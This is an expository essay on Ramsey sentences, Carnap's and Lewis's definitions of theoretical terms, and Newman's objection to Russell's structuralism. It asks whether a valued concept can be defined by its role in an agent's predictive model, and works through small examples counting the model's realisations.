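# Ramsey Sentences and Newman's Objection: Can a Valued Concept Be Defined by Its Role in a Predictive Model?

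## Defining a word by its role in a theory

A Ramsey sentence restates a theory without the theory's own new words. A claim about electrons becomes the claim that there is some kind of thing, left unnamed, that behaves as electrons do in the theory. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, described the device in *Theories* (1929). Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis later built methods of definition on it, in which a new word means whatever plays a certain role in the theory that introduced it.

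Philosophers have applied the idea mostly to the vocabulary of physics and psychology. One can also apply it to a valued concept, meaning one that an agent's preferences or moral judgements are about, such as happiness or rightness. The theory is then a predictive model, which is a theory or probability model, usually with hidden parts, that the agent uses to predict what it will observe. "Happiness" would mean whichever hidden part of the model plays the happiness role. However, the mathematician Max Newman argued in 1928 that almost any collection of the right size can fill a role specified by pure structure, so such a definition may not identify anything in particular.

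### Structure and symmetry

Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, define a structure as a non-empty set of objects together with an ordered list of relations on them. A relation, in this sense, is only a set, containing the pairs (or longer sequences) of objects that stand in it. Take three people, Ann, Ben and Cal, in descending order of height. "Taller than" is then the set {(Ann, Ben), (Ben, Cal), (Ann, Cal)}, and nothing about bodies or height remains in it. Three suitcases in descending order of weight have the same structure:

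```
Ann  →  Ben   →  Cal      (and Ann → Cal)     → : is taller than
 |       |        |
red  →  blue  →  green    (and red → green)   → : is heavier than
```

The vertical lines represent an isomorphism, a one-to-one matching between two systems that preserves all the relevant relations. Here, one person is taller than another exactly when the first person's suitcase is heavier than the second's.

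An automorphism is an isomorphism of a system with itself, in other words a symmetry. The height ordering has only the trivial one, which leaves everybody in place, since Ann alone is taller than two people. Now seat the three in a row and keep only the relation "sits next to":

```
Ann  —  Ben  —  Cal
```

If Ann and Cal swap places, who sits next to whom does not change. A definition that uses only this relation can single out Ben, as the one with two neighbours, but it cannot single out Ann, however long it is, because Cal meets every such condition that Ann meets.

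Treating relations as sets also loses meaning. In the philosopher W. V. Quine's stock example, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to the same animals, so they count as one property if a property is only the set of things that have it. Some information remains, because, as Frigg and Votsis point out, the set still rules out "creature with a pharynx", since some flatworms have a pharynx and no heart.

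### Ramsey's construction

Ramsey separated the facts a theory is meant to explain, which he called the primary system, from the theory's own vocabulary, the secondary system. Axioms govern the secondary vocabulary, and a "dictionary" connects it to the primary system. His example is a man whose experiences consist of seeing blue or red, feeling his eyes open or shut, and stepping forward or back. The man's theory is that he moves around a circuit of three places. Place 1 is always blue, place 2 alternates between blue and red, and he has found no law for place 3. One dictionary entry says that he sees blue at a given time if and only if, at that time, he is in a blue place and his eyes are open.

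Russell, Whitehead, Nicod and Carnap all seemed to Ramsey to suppose that the man can and must define "place 3 is blue" out of his experiences alone. Ramsey agreed that such a definition is always possible if the primary system is finite, because one can go through every set of facts compatible with the theory and write a definition for each. But the result is complicated and arbitrary. The man also can't simply invert the dictionary, because the secondary system has more degrees of freedom than the primary (five functions against three), and Ramsey thought that every useful theory has this surplus.

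His other objection is that explicit definitions make it hard to add to a theory. To define the colour of place 3 explicitly, the man has to stipulate something about the times when he is not looking, for example that the place is red unless he sees it to be blue. Suppose he later finds evidence that place 3 runs through a cycle of colours. He should be able to add an axiom and leave the rest of the theory unchanged. But the stipulation makes the new axiom false, so he has to change the definitions "and so the meaning of the whole".

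Ramsey proposed to write the theory like this instead:

(∃α, β, γ) : dictionary . axioms

Ramsey stated a theory as the claim that there are some α, β and γ for which the dictionary and the axioms hold. Later additions go inside the scope of the same opening quantifiers. Ramsey compared them to sentences in a story that begins "Once upon a time", which have no complete meaning outside the story. "Some β fits the theory and makes place 3 blue at noon" and "some β fits the theory and makes place 3 red at noon" can both be true, since the theory leaves the matter open. A contradiction arises only if both colours go under one quantifier. Ramsey also took α, β and γ purely extensionally, so any set of the right type may serve, whether or not it corresponds to a meaningful property.

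The general recipe has two steps. Call a term whose meaning one takes as given an observation term, and a term to be defined by its role in the theory a theoretical term. Write the whole theory as one sentence, T(o, t), where o stands for the observation terms and t for the theoretical ones. First replace every theoretical term with a variable. Then put "there are properties or relations such that" in front:

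∃X T(o, X)

Frigg and Votsis illustrate the procedure with the law that bodies with opposite charges attract, ∀x∀y [(P(x) ∧ N(y)) → A(x, y)]. They replace all three predicates, "positive", "negative" and "attracts", with variables and obtain ∃X∃Y∃Z ∀x∀y [(X(x) ∧ Y(y)) → Z(x, y)]. The example shows little beyond how the replacement works, because taking X to be the empty set is enough to make the sentence true. A serious theory has many more clauses, and usually some observation terms that are not replaced.

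According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013), a theory and its Ramsey sentence have exactly the same consequences in the observation language. The Ramsey sentence is therefore as good as the original theory for prediction. The theory implies its Ramsey sentence, so whatever follows from the Ramsey sentence also follows from the theory. Conversely, if an observation sentence follows from T(o, t), the derivation cannot depend on which things t names, because t does not occur in the conclusion. The same derivation works for any X that satisfies T, so the observation sentence also follows from the claim that such an X exists, which is the Ramsey sentence.

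### Carnap's sentence

Carnap believed the same construction was a new idea of his own when he presented it in 1955 as the "existentialised form" of a theory. Psillos (2000), in *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*, prints a 1958 letter in which Carnap says he checked Ramsey's book and found the idea there, in a passage he had underlined himself.

What Carnap added was a division of labour. The axioms of a theory inform us about the world and at the same time give its new terms whatever meaning they have, and his friend Carl Hempel doubted that anyone could pull these functions apart. In a lecture at Santa Barbara in December 1959 Carnap assigned the factual content to the Ramsey sentence and the meaning to a conditional, which philosophers now call the Carnap sentence:

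∃X T(o, X) → T(o, t)

If anything fills the roles, the terms name it. The two sentences together are logically equivalent to the original theory. To show that the conditional has no factual content, Carnap formed the conditional's Ramsey sentence, ∃Y [∃X T(o, X) → T(o, Y)], which is a truth of logic. If something satisfies T, we can choose it for Y. If nothing does, the "if" clause is false, so the conditional holds for any Y.

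The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the Carnap sentence is true by meaning. In ordinary semantics the theoretical terms already have an interpretation, which may be the wrong one. If something satisfies T but the things the terms name do not, the Carnap sentence is false. It works only as an instruction to interpret the terms so that T is true, if possible. Carnap formalized this instruction with David Hilbert's ε-operator, which selects an arbitrary representative from any non-empty class. Each theoretical term names a component of the representative selected from the class of things that satisfy T.

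Carnap did not require that only one thing fill the role, and Psillos explains that this was deliberate. Physicists want to be able to add postulates later that make a term more specific. A definition that settled everything now would hinder them, much as explicit definitions hindered the man with three places.

### Lewis's version

Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, kept the construction but changed what goes into it and what comes out. Its inputs are "O-terms", the words people understood before the theory. The O stands for "old" or "original", not "observational", so an O-term may be mathematical, causal, or even theoretical if an earlier theory supplied it. "T-terms" are the words the new theory introduces.

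*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) uses a story to show how the definitions work. A detective reconstructs a murder for an audience in a drawing room. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, that X had been Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The audience has never heard these names, and the detective does not explain them, but by the end everyone understands them as names for whoever did these things. If the story turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, the audience has to conclude that X is Plum.

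In Lewis's vocabulary the three suspects are a realisation of the story: an assignment of actual things to the variables that makes it come out true. A theory may have one realisation, none or several. With one, its terms name the components of that realisation. With none, they name nothing, as "phlogiston" names nothing, though Lewis allowed a term to name part of a near-realisation if the theory is only slightly wrong. He parted from Carnap over theories with several. One could let the terms name an arbitrarily chosen realisation, or one could say that they name nothing, and Lewis thought that both answers concede too much to people who regard a theory as a "mere formal abacus". He nevertheless settled for names that name nothing, on the ground that theorists can reasonably hope never to be in this position. The definition that results is

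t = the one and only X such that T(o, X)

and t names nothing if there is no such X or more than one.

This makes the theory stronger than its Ramsey sentence, because asserting the theory now includes asserting that it has exactly one realisation. Lewis treated that as a claim about how people use language, and proposed testing it by seeing what people would say if they discovered that an accepted theory had two realisations. If they call the theory false, Lewis's account of its terms is right, and if they call it true, Carnap's is. He admitted that they might not know what to say, in which case the two accounts are rival proposals for making an unsettled usage precise.

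The worry that such definitions are circular is easier to answer. Defining one new term by its role usually requires using the others. For example, a person who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry, so describing the role of the belief involves a desire, and describing the role of the desire involves beliefs. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, stress that Lewis avoids the circle by defining all the terms at once. The theory has to single out the whole sequence of things that fill the roles, and each term then names the thing at its place in that sequence.

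Lewis hoped that a theory would have a single realisation, but John Winnie had published a proof in 1967 that scientific theories cannot have one. Lewis accepted the proof but denied that it applied to his account. Winnie let some of the old words apply differently in different realisations, provided that the differences were confined to theoretical entities. For example, "is bigger than" had to keep its usual extension among visible things but could apply in any way to invisible ones. Lewis kept the application of such words fixed for all entities. These words include mixed predicates, which relate observable things to unobservable ones and which he thought were omnipresent in real theories. He conceded that a philosopher who used only an observation language might well run into multiple realisations, but said that "his project and his troubles are not mine". His optimism therefore depends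 a good deal on how rich a stock of old words one may start with.

### Two patients

A very small theory is enough to show what is at issue. An observer watches two patients, p1 and p2, and sees that p2 smiles and p1 does not. Her theory is that each patient hosts exactly one inner state, that the patients do not share a state, and that a patient smiles if and only if the state he hosts is Good. She understands "smiles" already and can tell the patients apart. "Hosts" and "Good" come in with the theory. Let x range over the two patients and s over inner states, and read ∃!s as "there is exactly one s such that". The Ramsey sentence is

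```
∃H ∃G [  ∀x ∃!s H(x, s)
       ∧ ¬∃s (H(p1, s) ∧ H(p2, s))
       ∧ ∀x ( Smiles(x) ↔ ∃s (H(x, s) ∧ G(s)) )  ]
```

In words, there are a relation H between patients and states and a set G of states such that each patient bears H to exactly one state, the two patients bear H to different states, and a patient smiles if and only if he bears H to a state in G. The matching Carnap sentence adds that if there are such an H and G, then hosting and Good are such a pair. On Lewis's definition, "Good" names the second member of that pair, provided there is exactly one such pair.

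Treating "hosts" as a new word is a substantive choice. It is a mixed predicate, because it relates observable patients to their unobservable inner states. Lewis would probably have counted it as an old word, since his 1970 paper assumes that we understand phrases like "is in the state" before we have the theory. But the observer may have got her states from a model fitted only to smiles. In that case, nobody has specified, independently of the model, what it would be for a patient to be in one of those states, so H has to be a variable like G.

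Suppose now that she cares about her patients and wants them to be in Good states. One reason to define "Good" by its role is that she does not have to list examples. She may never have identified an inner state in any other way, and a list would leave her guessing about states unlike those on it. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* gives the similar example of hormones. Physiologists could speak of a substance that certain cells secrete and that regulates certain reactions, and leave its composition to be worked out later.

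The role can also stay in use after the theory that first described it has been replaced. If a neuroscientist shows that one particular pattern of firing, and nothing else, plays the role of the Good state, it follows by deduction that the pattern is the Good state, as with X and Plum. The observer doesn't have to decide again what to care about. Lewis expected this to happen with mental states in general. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* he proposed to collect the platitudes about the causes and effects of pain, belief and other mental states, treat the collection as a theory, and leave neurophysiologists to find which states play those roles.

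Lewis considered two ways to define the terms when the old theory turns out to be partly false. One is to define them always by the current version of the theory, so that their meaning changes with every revision. The other is to define them always by the original version, so that they name whatever comes nearest to realising it. He found each defensible but thought both had drawbacks, and he did not choose. The choice matters more for the observer than for a physicist, because if the meaning changes with each revision, she may also be changing what she wants every time she improves her model.

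Both advantages presuppose that the role has a definite occupant. Butterfield and Gomes have simple replies for everyday cases in which it seems to have several. For instance, many actors have played Macbeth, but only one does in a given production on a given night, so narrowing the context leaves a single occupant. They regard Newman's objection as a deeper and more general challenge about how words refer at all. If the objection carries over to the two patients, many different pairs H and G satisfy the observer's theory. "Good" would then name nothing under Lewis's rule and an arbitrary choice under Carnap's, and her wish that her patients be in Good states would have no definite object. In this case, the word to be defined stands for something an agent values, and the theory is the agent's own predictive model. Whether the objection carries over depends on what she may hold fixed besides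 structure.

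## Russell's account of matter and Newman's objection of 1928

Newman was objecting to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), which asks what we can know about the parts of the physical world that nobody perceives. Russell answered that we can infer a good deal about their structure but nothing about their intrinsic character.

Russell's argument starts from percepts, his word for the patches of colour, noises, smells and so on that a person notices. All the evidence for physics consists of percepts. We believe what astronomers say about the sun and moon, for example, because we see an eclipse when they predict one. But on Russell's causal theory of perception, a percept occurs in the perceiver's head, at the end of a process that starts at the object and passes through the air, the eye and the optic nerve. It gives her at best a starting point for inferences about the object.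 Demopoulos and Friedman, whose work in the 1980s brought Newman's paper back to philosophers' attention, trace Russell's whole thesis to this idea that we are not "directly acquainted" with physical objects.

The inferences rely on the principle that different percepts have different causes. If a person hears two notes at once, two physically different stimuli have reached her ear. Notes of different pitch form a series, so Russell assumed that their stimuli also form a series, "in respect of some character which corresponds causally with pitch". He thought we cannot know what this character is like in itself. Similarly, a physicist may use the difference between blue and red but not the blueness of blue. Russell thought that if one person saw red wherever another saw green, and vice versa, nobody could discover it and it would do no harm.

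Such an inference can establish only structure. For Russell, two systems have the same structure when they are isomorphic, as a map is to its region or a gramophone record is to its music. Two relations with the same structure share all their logical properties, such as transitivity, and he took this to explain why our knowledge of physics is mathematical. He allowed that a stimulus can have structure that the percept lacks, since our view of a man half a mile away does not change when he frowns.

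Russell exempted at least one valued quality from this treatment. He wrote that we can't infer from the beauty of a picture that the light reaching the eye is beautiful, because beauty may depend on the actual qualities of what we see. In a footnote he added that if beauty depended only on form, a musical score would have to be as beautiful as the music. He thought physics could ignore this question, since nothing in physics depends on the actual qualities.

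### "There is a relation"

Newman had helped Russell with two chapters of the book. He read his criticism to the Cambridge Moral Science Club in December 1927 and published it the following April. *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman 1928) begins with considerable sympathy for Russell's view. It compares our percepts to a few small patches on a large white screen, where chemical treatment has brought out fragments of red circles with a common centre. It would be reasonable to infer that complete circles run through the whole screen, even if nobody could treat the rest of it. Newman also found it attractive to suppose that we know about unperceived things what a blind man could learn about a picture from being told. He rejected the view that we know *only* structure.

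A collection of things has no structure without a relation among them. Newman's example is a set of dots with no lines between them. It is meaningless to ask what structure such a set has. Russell's physicist knows that the external world has a structure W, but knows nothing about the relation that generates W except that the relation exists. So he can claim only that the world has structure W with respect to some relation R.

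But Russell's own definition makes a relation a mere set of pairs, and it is easy to find one with any structure one likes. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, gives a short proof, which he credits to the philosopher Jeff Ketland. Take a set U with a relation R on it, and any set V with at least as many members. Match each member x of U with a different member r(x) of V. Then define a relation on V by copying R across:

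R′ = { (r(x), r(y)) : (x, y) is in R }

The matched part of V now has exactly the structure of U. For instance, if we match Ann, Ben and Cal, in descending order of height, with a teacup, the Moon and the number seven, the copied relation is {(teacup, Moon), (Moon, seven), (teacup, seven)}. This relation has the same structure as "taller than", even though there is nothing the teacup has more of than the Moon has.

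So if R can be any set of pairs, the world has structure W with respect to some R whenever it contains the right number of things. Russell's physicist can then learn from experience only that unperceived things exist and how many there are.

Newman did not count the relations that would do, but the count is easy. Suppose that there are four events, a, b, c and d, and that W is a directed cycle, in which each event points to the next and the last points back to the first. Draw the cycle with four empty places and put the events into the places. There are 4! = 24 ways to do this. The orders a, b, c, d and b, c, d, a produce the same set of pairs, {(a, b), (b, c), (c, d), (d, a)}, because rotating the cycle is an automorphism. Each relation therefore turns up four times among the 24, which leaves six:

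```
a → b → c → d → a        a → c → d → b → a
a → b → d → c → a        a → d → b → c → a
a → c → b → d → a        a → d → c → b → a
```

In general, there are n!/|Aut| relations with a given structure on a set of n objects, where |Aut| is the number of automorphisms of that structure. The last two structures in the table are Newman's examples: four people each of whom knows exactly two of the others, and one thing related to each of three others.

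| Structure on four objects | Automorphisms | Relations with that structure |
|---|---|---|
| Linear order | 1 | 24 |
| Directed cycle | 4 | 6 |
| Ring of mutual acquaintances | 8 | 3 |
| One object related to the other three | 6 | 4 |

The two numbers in each row multiply to 24, the number of ways to put four objects into four places. Fewer relations have a more symmetrical structure, but such a structure also distinguishes the objects less. Suppose someone defined "the best state" as the top state in a ranking of four, and specified only that the ranking is a linear order. Each state comes top in 6 of the 24 possible rankings, so the definition does not favour any of them.

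One might object that Russell did not mean just any relation. If four notes rise in pitch, 24 relations put their stimuli in a series, but only one of these series matches the notes, and Russell specified a character that "corresponds causally with pitch". Newman's answer can be inferred from his remarks on "causal continuity", which he took to be Russell's name for the relation that generates the structure of the world. If we know only structure, the phrase can only label whatever relation has structure W. If we know anything directly about the nature of causal continuity, we know something about the external world that is not structural.

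### Restricting the relations

Newman thought the only way to resist was to stop counting every set of pairs as a relation. A defender of Russell might distinguish "real" relations from "fictitious" ones. Newman defined a fictitious relation as one whose only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. An example is a relation defined only by listing three ordered pairs: the teacup and the Moon, the Moon and the number seven, and the teacup and the number seven. Perhaps the world has structure W with respect to a real relation, and perhaps not every structure is generated by one.

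Newman granted that if we knew only that some objects exist, we could not show that real relations of every structure hold among them. We could hardly name them. But Russell's physicist is supposed to know W, so he can draw a map of W and name each event after its dot. Once the events have names, real relations are easy to find. Suppose we want a relation that links an event a to each of three others, α, β and γ, and links no other pair. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is such a relation. (It also holds from α to a, but "x has a Latin name and y has a Greek one" holds only from a to the others.) The relation is artificial, but it is more than a bare list of pairs.

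This seems to be the weakest step in the paper. Naming the events after the dots requires choosing a particular matching between events and dots, but the claim that the world has structure W guarantees only that some matching exists. A defender could also reply that a relation that holds only because of how we named things is not what anybody meant by a real relation. Newman expected such a reply and thought it would force the defender to call such relations trivial and the intended one important.

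Russell had used "important" in a similar way. Geometry can be interpreted as a theory about sets of real numbers or as a theory about physical space, and he called the physical interpretation the important one. Newman pointed out that there is a criterion in this case, because only the physical interpretation involves our percepts. There is no such criterion for relations between unperceived events, because we know only which events each relation links, and the relations in question link the same events. Importance would have to be one of the basic unanalysable qualities of the world, which Newman thought absurd. David Lewis later defended a distinction of roughly this kind, between natural properties and arbitrary collections.

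Newman argued that even if somebody could mark off a privileged class of relations, the defender would still need evidence that relations in the class fail to generate some structures. Otherwise the claim would exclude nothing. He thought our experience with familiar objects suggested the opposite. Likewise, any later attempt to save a role definition by restricting what may fill the role needs a restriction tight enough to leave some structures unrealised.

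Newman concluded that to know more about unperceived events than that they exist, we must understand some relation between them directly. His candidate was "causal proximity", which holds when two events happen near each other, overlap, or something of the sort. With that relation fixed, claims about structure can be false. For example, if causal proximity arranges four events in a ring, the claim that it arranges them in a row is false.

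But he thought the amended theory loses much of the original's appeal. We learn what proximity is from percepts that are near each other, and we would have to stretch the concept to apply it inside atoms. And once we admit direct knowledge of one non-structural feature, someone may ask why we don't know others in the same way. Eilan (2013), in *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception*, goes much further in that direction. She gives up the causal theory of perception so that experience can provide knowledge of the intrinsic properties of objects. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, reports a common complaint that replies to Newman "give up the spirit" of structural realism, the view that we should believe only what our theories tell us about the structure of the unobservable world.

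### The letters

Russell wrote to Newman on 24 April 1928. Grattan-Guinness (2012), in *Logic, Topology and Physics*, prints the letter with the three that followed. Russell accepted that his statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial" and was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed this himself. He agreed that attributing a structure to the physical world is in effect only stating a number. He added that this is not quite as trivial as it seems if the number is finite, which he thought "not improbable".

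He also explained that he had not really intended to say that we know nothing except structure. He had always assumed that percepts and unperceived events belong to one continuous space-time, and in particular that "co-punctuality", the relation among five events that share a common region, can hold between them. This assumption was so basic to his thinking that he had not noticed that he appeared to deny it. Co-punctuality can also hold among percepts, and Russell thought we can perceive it. He had not yet worked out how far it would protect him from Newman's criticism, or how much it would weaken the rest of his metaphysics.

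Newman replied on 29 May that he had made no positive proposal because he had no complete system to offer. He doubted that even "causal proximity" between unperceived events had a clear enough meaning, although his own paper had ended with it. He was inclined to start from the notion of things happening one after another in the same place, which he felt he understood directly even for events that nobody perceives. Russell thought that "something of the sort may well be right" and invited him to stay. In September Newman sent a long letter about how topology might describe space-time. He complained in it that he saw little reason to believe in the events on which Russell's theory rests. Russell seems never to have answered the letter, and he never published a reply to the 1928 paper.

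Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, thinks that philosophers have misunderstood the first letter. In his view the parenthesis lacks a "not", and Russell meant that the claim is less trivial if the number of events is *not* finite. Landini's argument relies on well-orderings, linear orders in which every non-empty subset has a first member. All well-orderings of four objects have the same structure, so if we know that the relation is a well-ordering, the number of objects determines its structure, but this is not true of infinitely many objects. The positive whole numbers in their usual order have no last member, but they have one if we move 1 to the end, and both arrangements are well-orderings. Russell assumed in his construction of space-time points that events can be well-ordered, and he noted that an infinity of them would suffice for a continuous space-time.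 On Landini's reading, Russell's theory had already avoided the problem as Russell understood it.

Landini admits that the typed letter, which Russell corrected by hand and signed, shows no sign of a missing word. He adds that one can read the sentence his way without inserting anything. But the printed sentence also makes good sense in the ordinary reading, because the claim that the world contains exactly some finite number of events is very specific and would be hard to test. The "not" would not help against Newman either. An infinite collection can be well-ordered with a last member or without one, so anyone who claims that *some* relation on it has either structure is still stating only the size of the collection. If Landini is right about what Russell had in mind, Russell had misread the objection.

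Landini also holds that the rest of the letter concedes little. Russell assumed that percepts are correlated with their causes, which is not knowledge of what the causes are like or how they are related to each other. That may be so, but it is knowledge of a particular relation between unperceived events and percepts, which the strict thesis does not allow. Russell's later work also points to a real concession. Grattan-Guinness quotes *Human Knowledge* (1948), where Russell requires the ordering relation of space-time to come from experience, since otherwise a statement about the geometry of space-time lacks substantial empirical content. This is very close to Newman's conclusion, though Russell did not name him.

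### Is a structural claim uninformative?

Votsis defends structural realism against the charge that it is either trivial or false. He accepts that merely claiming that some relation has a certain structure is uninformative, but he thinks structural realists claim more. They discover relations between observable things, work out the structure of those relations, and infer that the corresponding relations between unobservable things have the same structure. Set theory could supply that structure without any observation, but it would also supply every other structure of the same size. Votsis compares this with counting two piles of 133 and 123 objects and finding 256. Arithmetic gives the same total, but we still learn something about the objects by counting them, as the consequences of a miscount show.

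The comparison fails when someone makes a mistake. Someone who miscounts and reports 250 objects has made a false statement. Suppose a physicist concludes that four unobservable events form a line, when the relation she was investigating arranges them in a ring. If she claims only that *some* relation arranges them in a line, she is still right, because 24 relations do. Her mistake makes her claim false only if the claim is about a particular relation, such as the one that corresponds to what she observed. Votsis's claim is informative because it includes the word "corresponding". But the correspondence rests on Russell's assumption about how percepts depend on their causes, which is a non-structural constraint.

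Votsis takes his reply to the charge of falsity from Quine. Demopoulos and Friedman had suggested that a background theory determines which relation we mean. Quine also held that we need a background theory, but its words need interpreting by a further theory, and so on without end. Votsis infers that nobody can single out the relations in the world uniquely, so a structural realist is no worse off than anybody else. A physicist may be able to accept this, since her predictions are the same whichever relation she means. It is harder to accept for the observer of the two patients, who wants them to be in Good states and wants there to be a fact about which states those are.

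Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, argues that Newman's objection can be read in two ways. On the first reading, what Russell's physicist knows is expressed by a Ramsey sentence that replaces every non-logical term, including observation terms, with a variable. His knowledge then does amount to a claim about how many objects there are. On the second, his knowledge singles out a structure up to isomorphism, so he knows how the relations arrange the objects but not which objects occupy which places. Lutz considers this far from trivial, and thinks that what Newman presents as an objection then simply expresses structural realism.

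Four events and the relation that actually holds among them illustrate the difference. A physicist who knows that *this* relation forms a directed cycle can conclude that it does not form a line, which he could not do if he knew only that some relation forms a cycle. He still can't tell the events apart by their positions, since a rotation takes any event to any other. He could if the relation were a linear order. A definition of "the best state" as the top of a ranking would therefore work if the ranking were given, but fail if any ranking with the right structure would do.

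Newman would probably have agreed that such knowledge is worth having. He wrote that "the only important statements about structure" concern the structure set up by a definite relation. He objected that Russell could not appeal to a definite relation while claiming to know nothing about it except its structure. Lutz's distinction shows that a theory reduces to a claim about the number of things only if variables replace *all* its non-logical words. A Ramsey sentence usually keeps the theory's observation terms, and according to *The Newman Objection to Ramsey-Sentence Structuralism, II* (2013), it is true if and only if the theory has a model that is empirically correct and contains the right number of unobservable things.

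## Ramsey sentences that keep their observation terms

A Ramsey sentence that keeps its observation terms can be false however many things the world contains. Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, gives a small example:

∀x (F(x) → T(x)) ∧ ∀x (T(x) → K(x))

Let the observation terms F and K mean "took the medicine" and "smiles", and let the theoretical term T mean "is well". The theory is then that everyone who took the medicine is well and that everyone who is well smiles. Its Ramsey sentence amounts to the claim that there is some property that everyone who took the medicine has and that only people who smile have. This is logically equivalent to "everyone who took the medicine smiles". If they all smile, having taken the medicine is itself such a property. If even one of them does not smile, there is no such property, and the Ramsey sentence is false.

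The word "well" keeps much less of its content. Suppose that three of ten patients took the medicine and that five smile, including those three. Any set that contains the three and nobody outside the five satisfies the theory. There are four such sets, because each of the other two smiling patients can be included or left out. The observations narrow down who is well, but the theory doesn't determine whether those two patients are well.

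### The claim about observational consequences

Demopoulos and Friedman extended Newman's argument to Ramsey sentences of this kind in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, a version of their 1985 article. They claimed that if a theory is consistent, all its purely observational consequences are true, and the world contains the right number of things, then the truth of its Ramsey sentence follows from set theory alone. In their words, "the truth of physical theory reduces to the truth of its observational consequences". Any two theories with the same observational consequences would then be equally true.

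They noticed that Hilary Putnam had rediscovered nearly the same argument. His version uses models in the logician's sense, which are systems of objects and relations, possibly purely mathematical, in which a theory's axioms hold. (An agent's predictive model is a theory, so it has models in this sense.) Putnam takes a theory whose observational consequences are all true and a model of it with as many objects as the world. He pairs the model's objects one to one with the things in the world and copies the model's relations onto those things, as one can copy "taller than" onto a teacup, the Moon and the number seven. He then lets each theoretical term name the corresponding copy. The theory is true under this interpretation, however arbitrary the pairing.

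Putnam aimed the argument at realists who think a theory could pass every possible test and still be false. Demopoulos and Friedman could not find a clear statement of which kind of realism it refutes. They concluded, more cautiously, that neither Russell nor the positivists who followed him had correctly explained how theoretical words refer.

Their own claim turned out to be almost right. Ketland found in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004) that a theory's observational consequences can all be true while its Ramsey sentence is false. His *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II* (2009) gives a simpler counterexample, which he credits to Johan van Benthem. In a slightly more concrete version, there is an endless sequence of days numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, whose order anyone can observe. A theory adds a hidden property, "lucky". At least one day is lucky, day 0 is not, and if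 a day is not lucky then neither is the next. Starting from day 0, we can rule out each day in turn, so no set of days fits this description and the Ramsey sentence is false.

But the theory has no false observational consequences if observational sentences can quantify over days but not over sets of days. The same sentences of this kind are true of the real sequence and of certain longer ones, which have extra days after all the numbered ones. In a longer sequence the extra days can be the lucky ones, so the theory holds there. Any observational consequence of the theory is therefore true of the longer sequence, and so of the real one.

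Counterexamples like this need infinitely many objects. Ketland proved that in a finite world the Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the theory's observational consequences are true, provided these can quantify over everything there is. In *Does the Truth of a Ramsey Sentence Reduce to its Observational Consequences?*, he explains that the general case needs a stronger condition than true consequences, namely that the theory has a model whose observable part matches that of the real world.

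### Ketland's theorem

Ketland's 2004 paper divides the world into observable and unobservable objects and uses separate variables for each. Observation terms apply only to observable objects, purely theoretical terms apply only to unobservable ones, and mixed predicates relate the two. Ketland replaces both the purely theoretical and the mixed predicates with variables. The Ramsey sentence quantifies over unobservable objects, so someone who believes it can still be committed to their existence.

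The theorem is that the Ramsey sentence is true if and only if there is a full model M that meets three conditions, which *Ramsey sentence theorem (two-sorted)* (2012) sets out compactly:

1. The theory is true in M.
2. M has as many unobservable objects as the world has.
3. The observable part of M is isomorphic to the observable part of the world.

Ketland calls a model that meets the third condition "empirically correct". "Full" means that the variables for properties and relations range over every set of objects, every set of pairs, and so on.

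To prove this, suppose first that the Ramsey sentence is true. Then some relations among the actual objects satisfy the theory, and the objects together with these relations form a model of the required kind.

Now suppose that we have such a model. The third condition gives us a matching φ between the model's observable objects and the real ones that preserves the observable relations. The second condition gives us a one-to-one matching ψ between the model's hidden objects and the real ones. In the case of the two patients, where H stands for "hosts" and G for "Good", we copy both across:

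H* = { (φ(x), ψ(s)) : (x, s) is in H }

G* = { ψ(s) : s is in G }

The real objects, arranged by H* and G*, are isomorphic to the model. The same sentences are true in isomorphic systems, so the theory holds of the real objects. Since there are a relation and a set for which the theory holds, the Ramsey sentence is true.

For example, suppose that the world contains four inner states, a, b, c and d. Somebody writes down a model in which the numbers 1 to 4 take their place, and matches the numbers with the states at random:

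```
             model           matching ψ       world
hosts:       p1–1, p2–2      1 → c            p1–c, p2–a
Good:        2, 3            2 → a            a, d
                             3 → d
                             4 → b
```

The model fits the observation that p2 smiles and p1 does not, because p2 hosts a Good state and p1 does not. The copy in the right-hand column fits equally well. State a counts as Good in the copy only because the matching happened to pair it with the number 2, and any of the other 23 matchings would have worked too.

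The proof can treat G* as a property because the quantifiers range over all sets, even though a and d may have nothing in common except that the matching put them together. If the only properties of states were {a, b} and {c, d}, for example, then {a, d} could not be a value of the variable G, and this copy of the model would not be a realisation. The same goes for H*, which is an arbitrary set of pairs.

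### Forty-eight realisations

How many realisations does the observer's theory have? If there are N inner states, the theory allows N choices for the state that p1 hosts and N − 1 for the state that p2 hosts, since the patients do not share one. The set G has to include p2's state, because he smiles, and exclude p1's, because he does not. Each of the remaining N − 2 states can be in or out of G. The number of realisations is therefore

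N(N − 1) · 2^(N−2)

This is 2 for two states, 48 for four, and 23,040 for ten. With four states, the 48 realisations have three different structures:

| Number of Good states | Symmetries | Realisations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 24 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |

A symmetry rearranges the states without changing which patient hosts which state or which states are Good. If only p2's state is Good, the two states without a host are alike and can swap. They can also swap if both are Good, but not if only one is. In each row, the number of symmetries times the number of realisations is 24, as with Newman's structures. So even if the observer knew how many states are Good, 12 or 24 realisations would still be possible.

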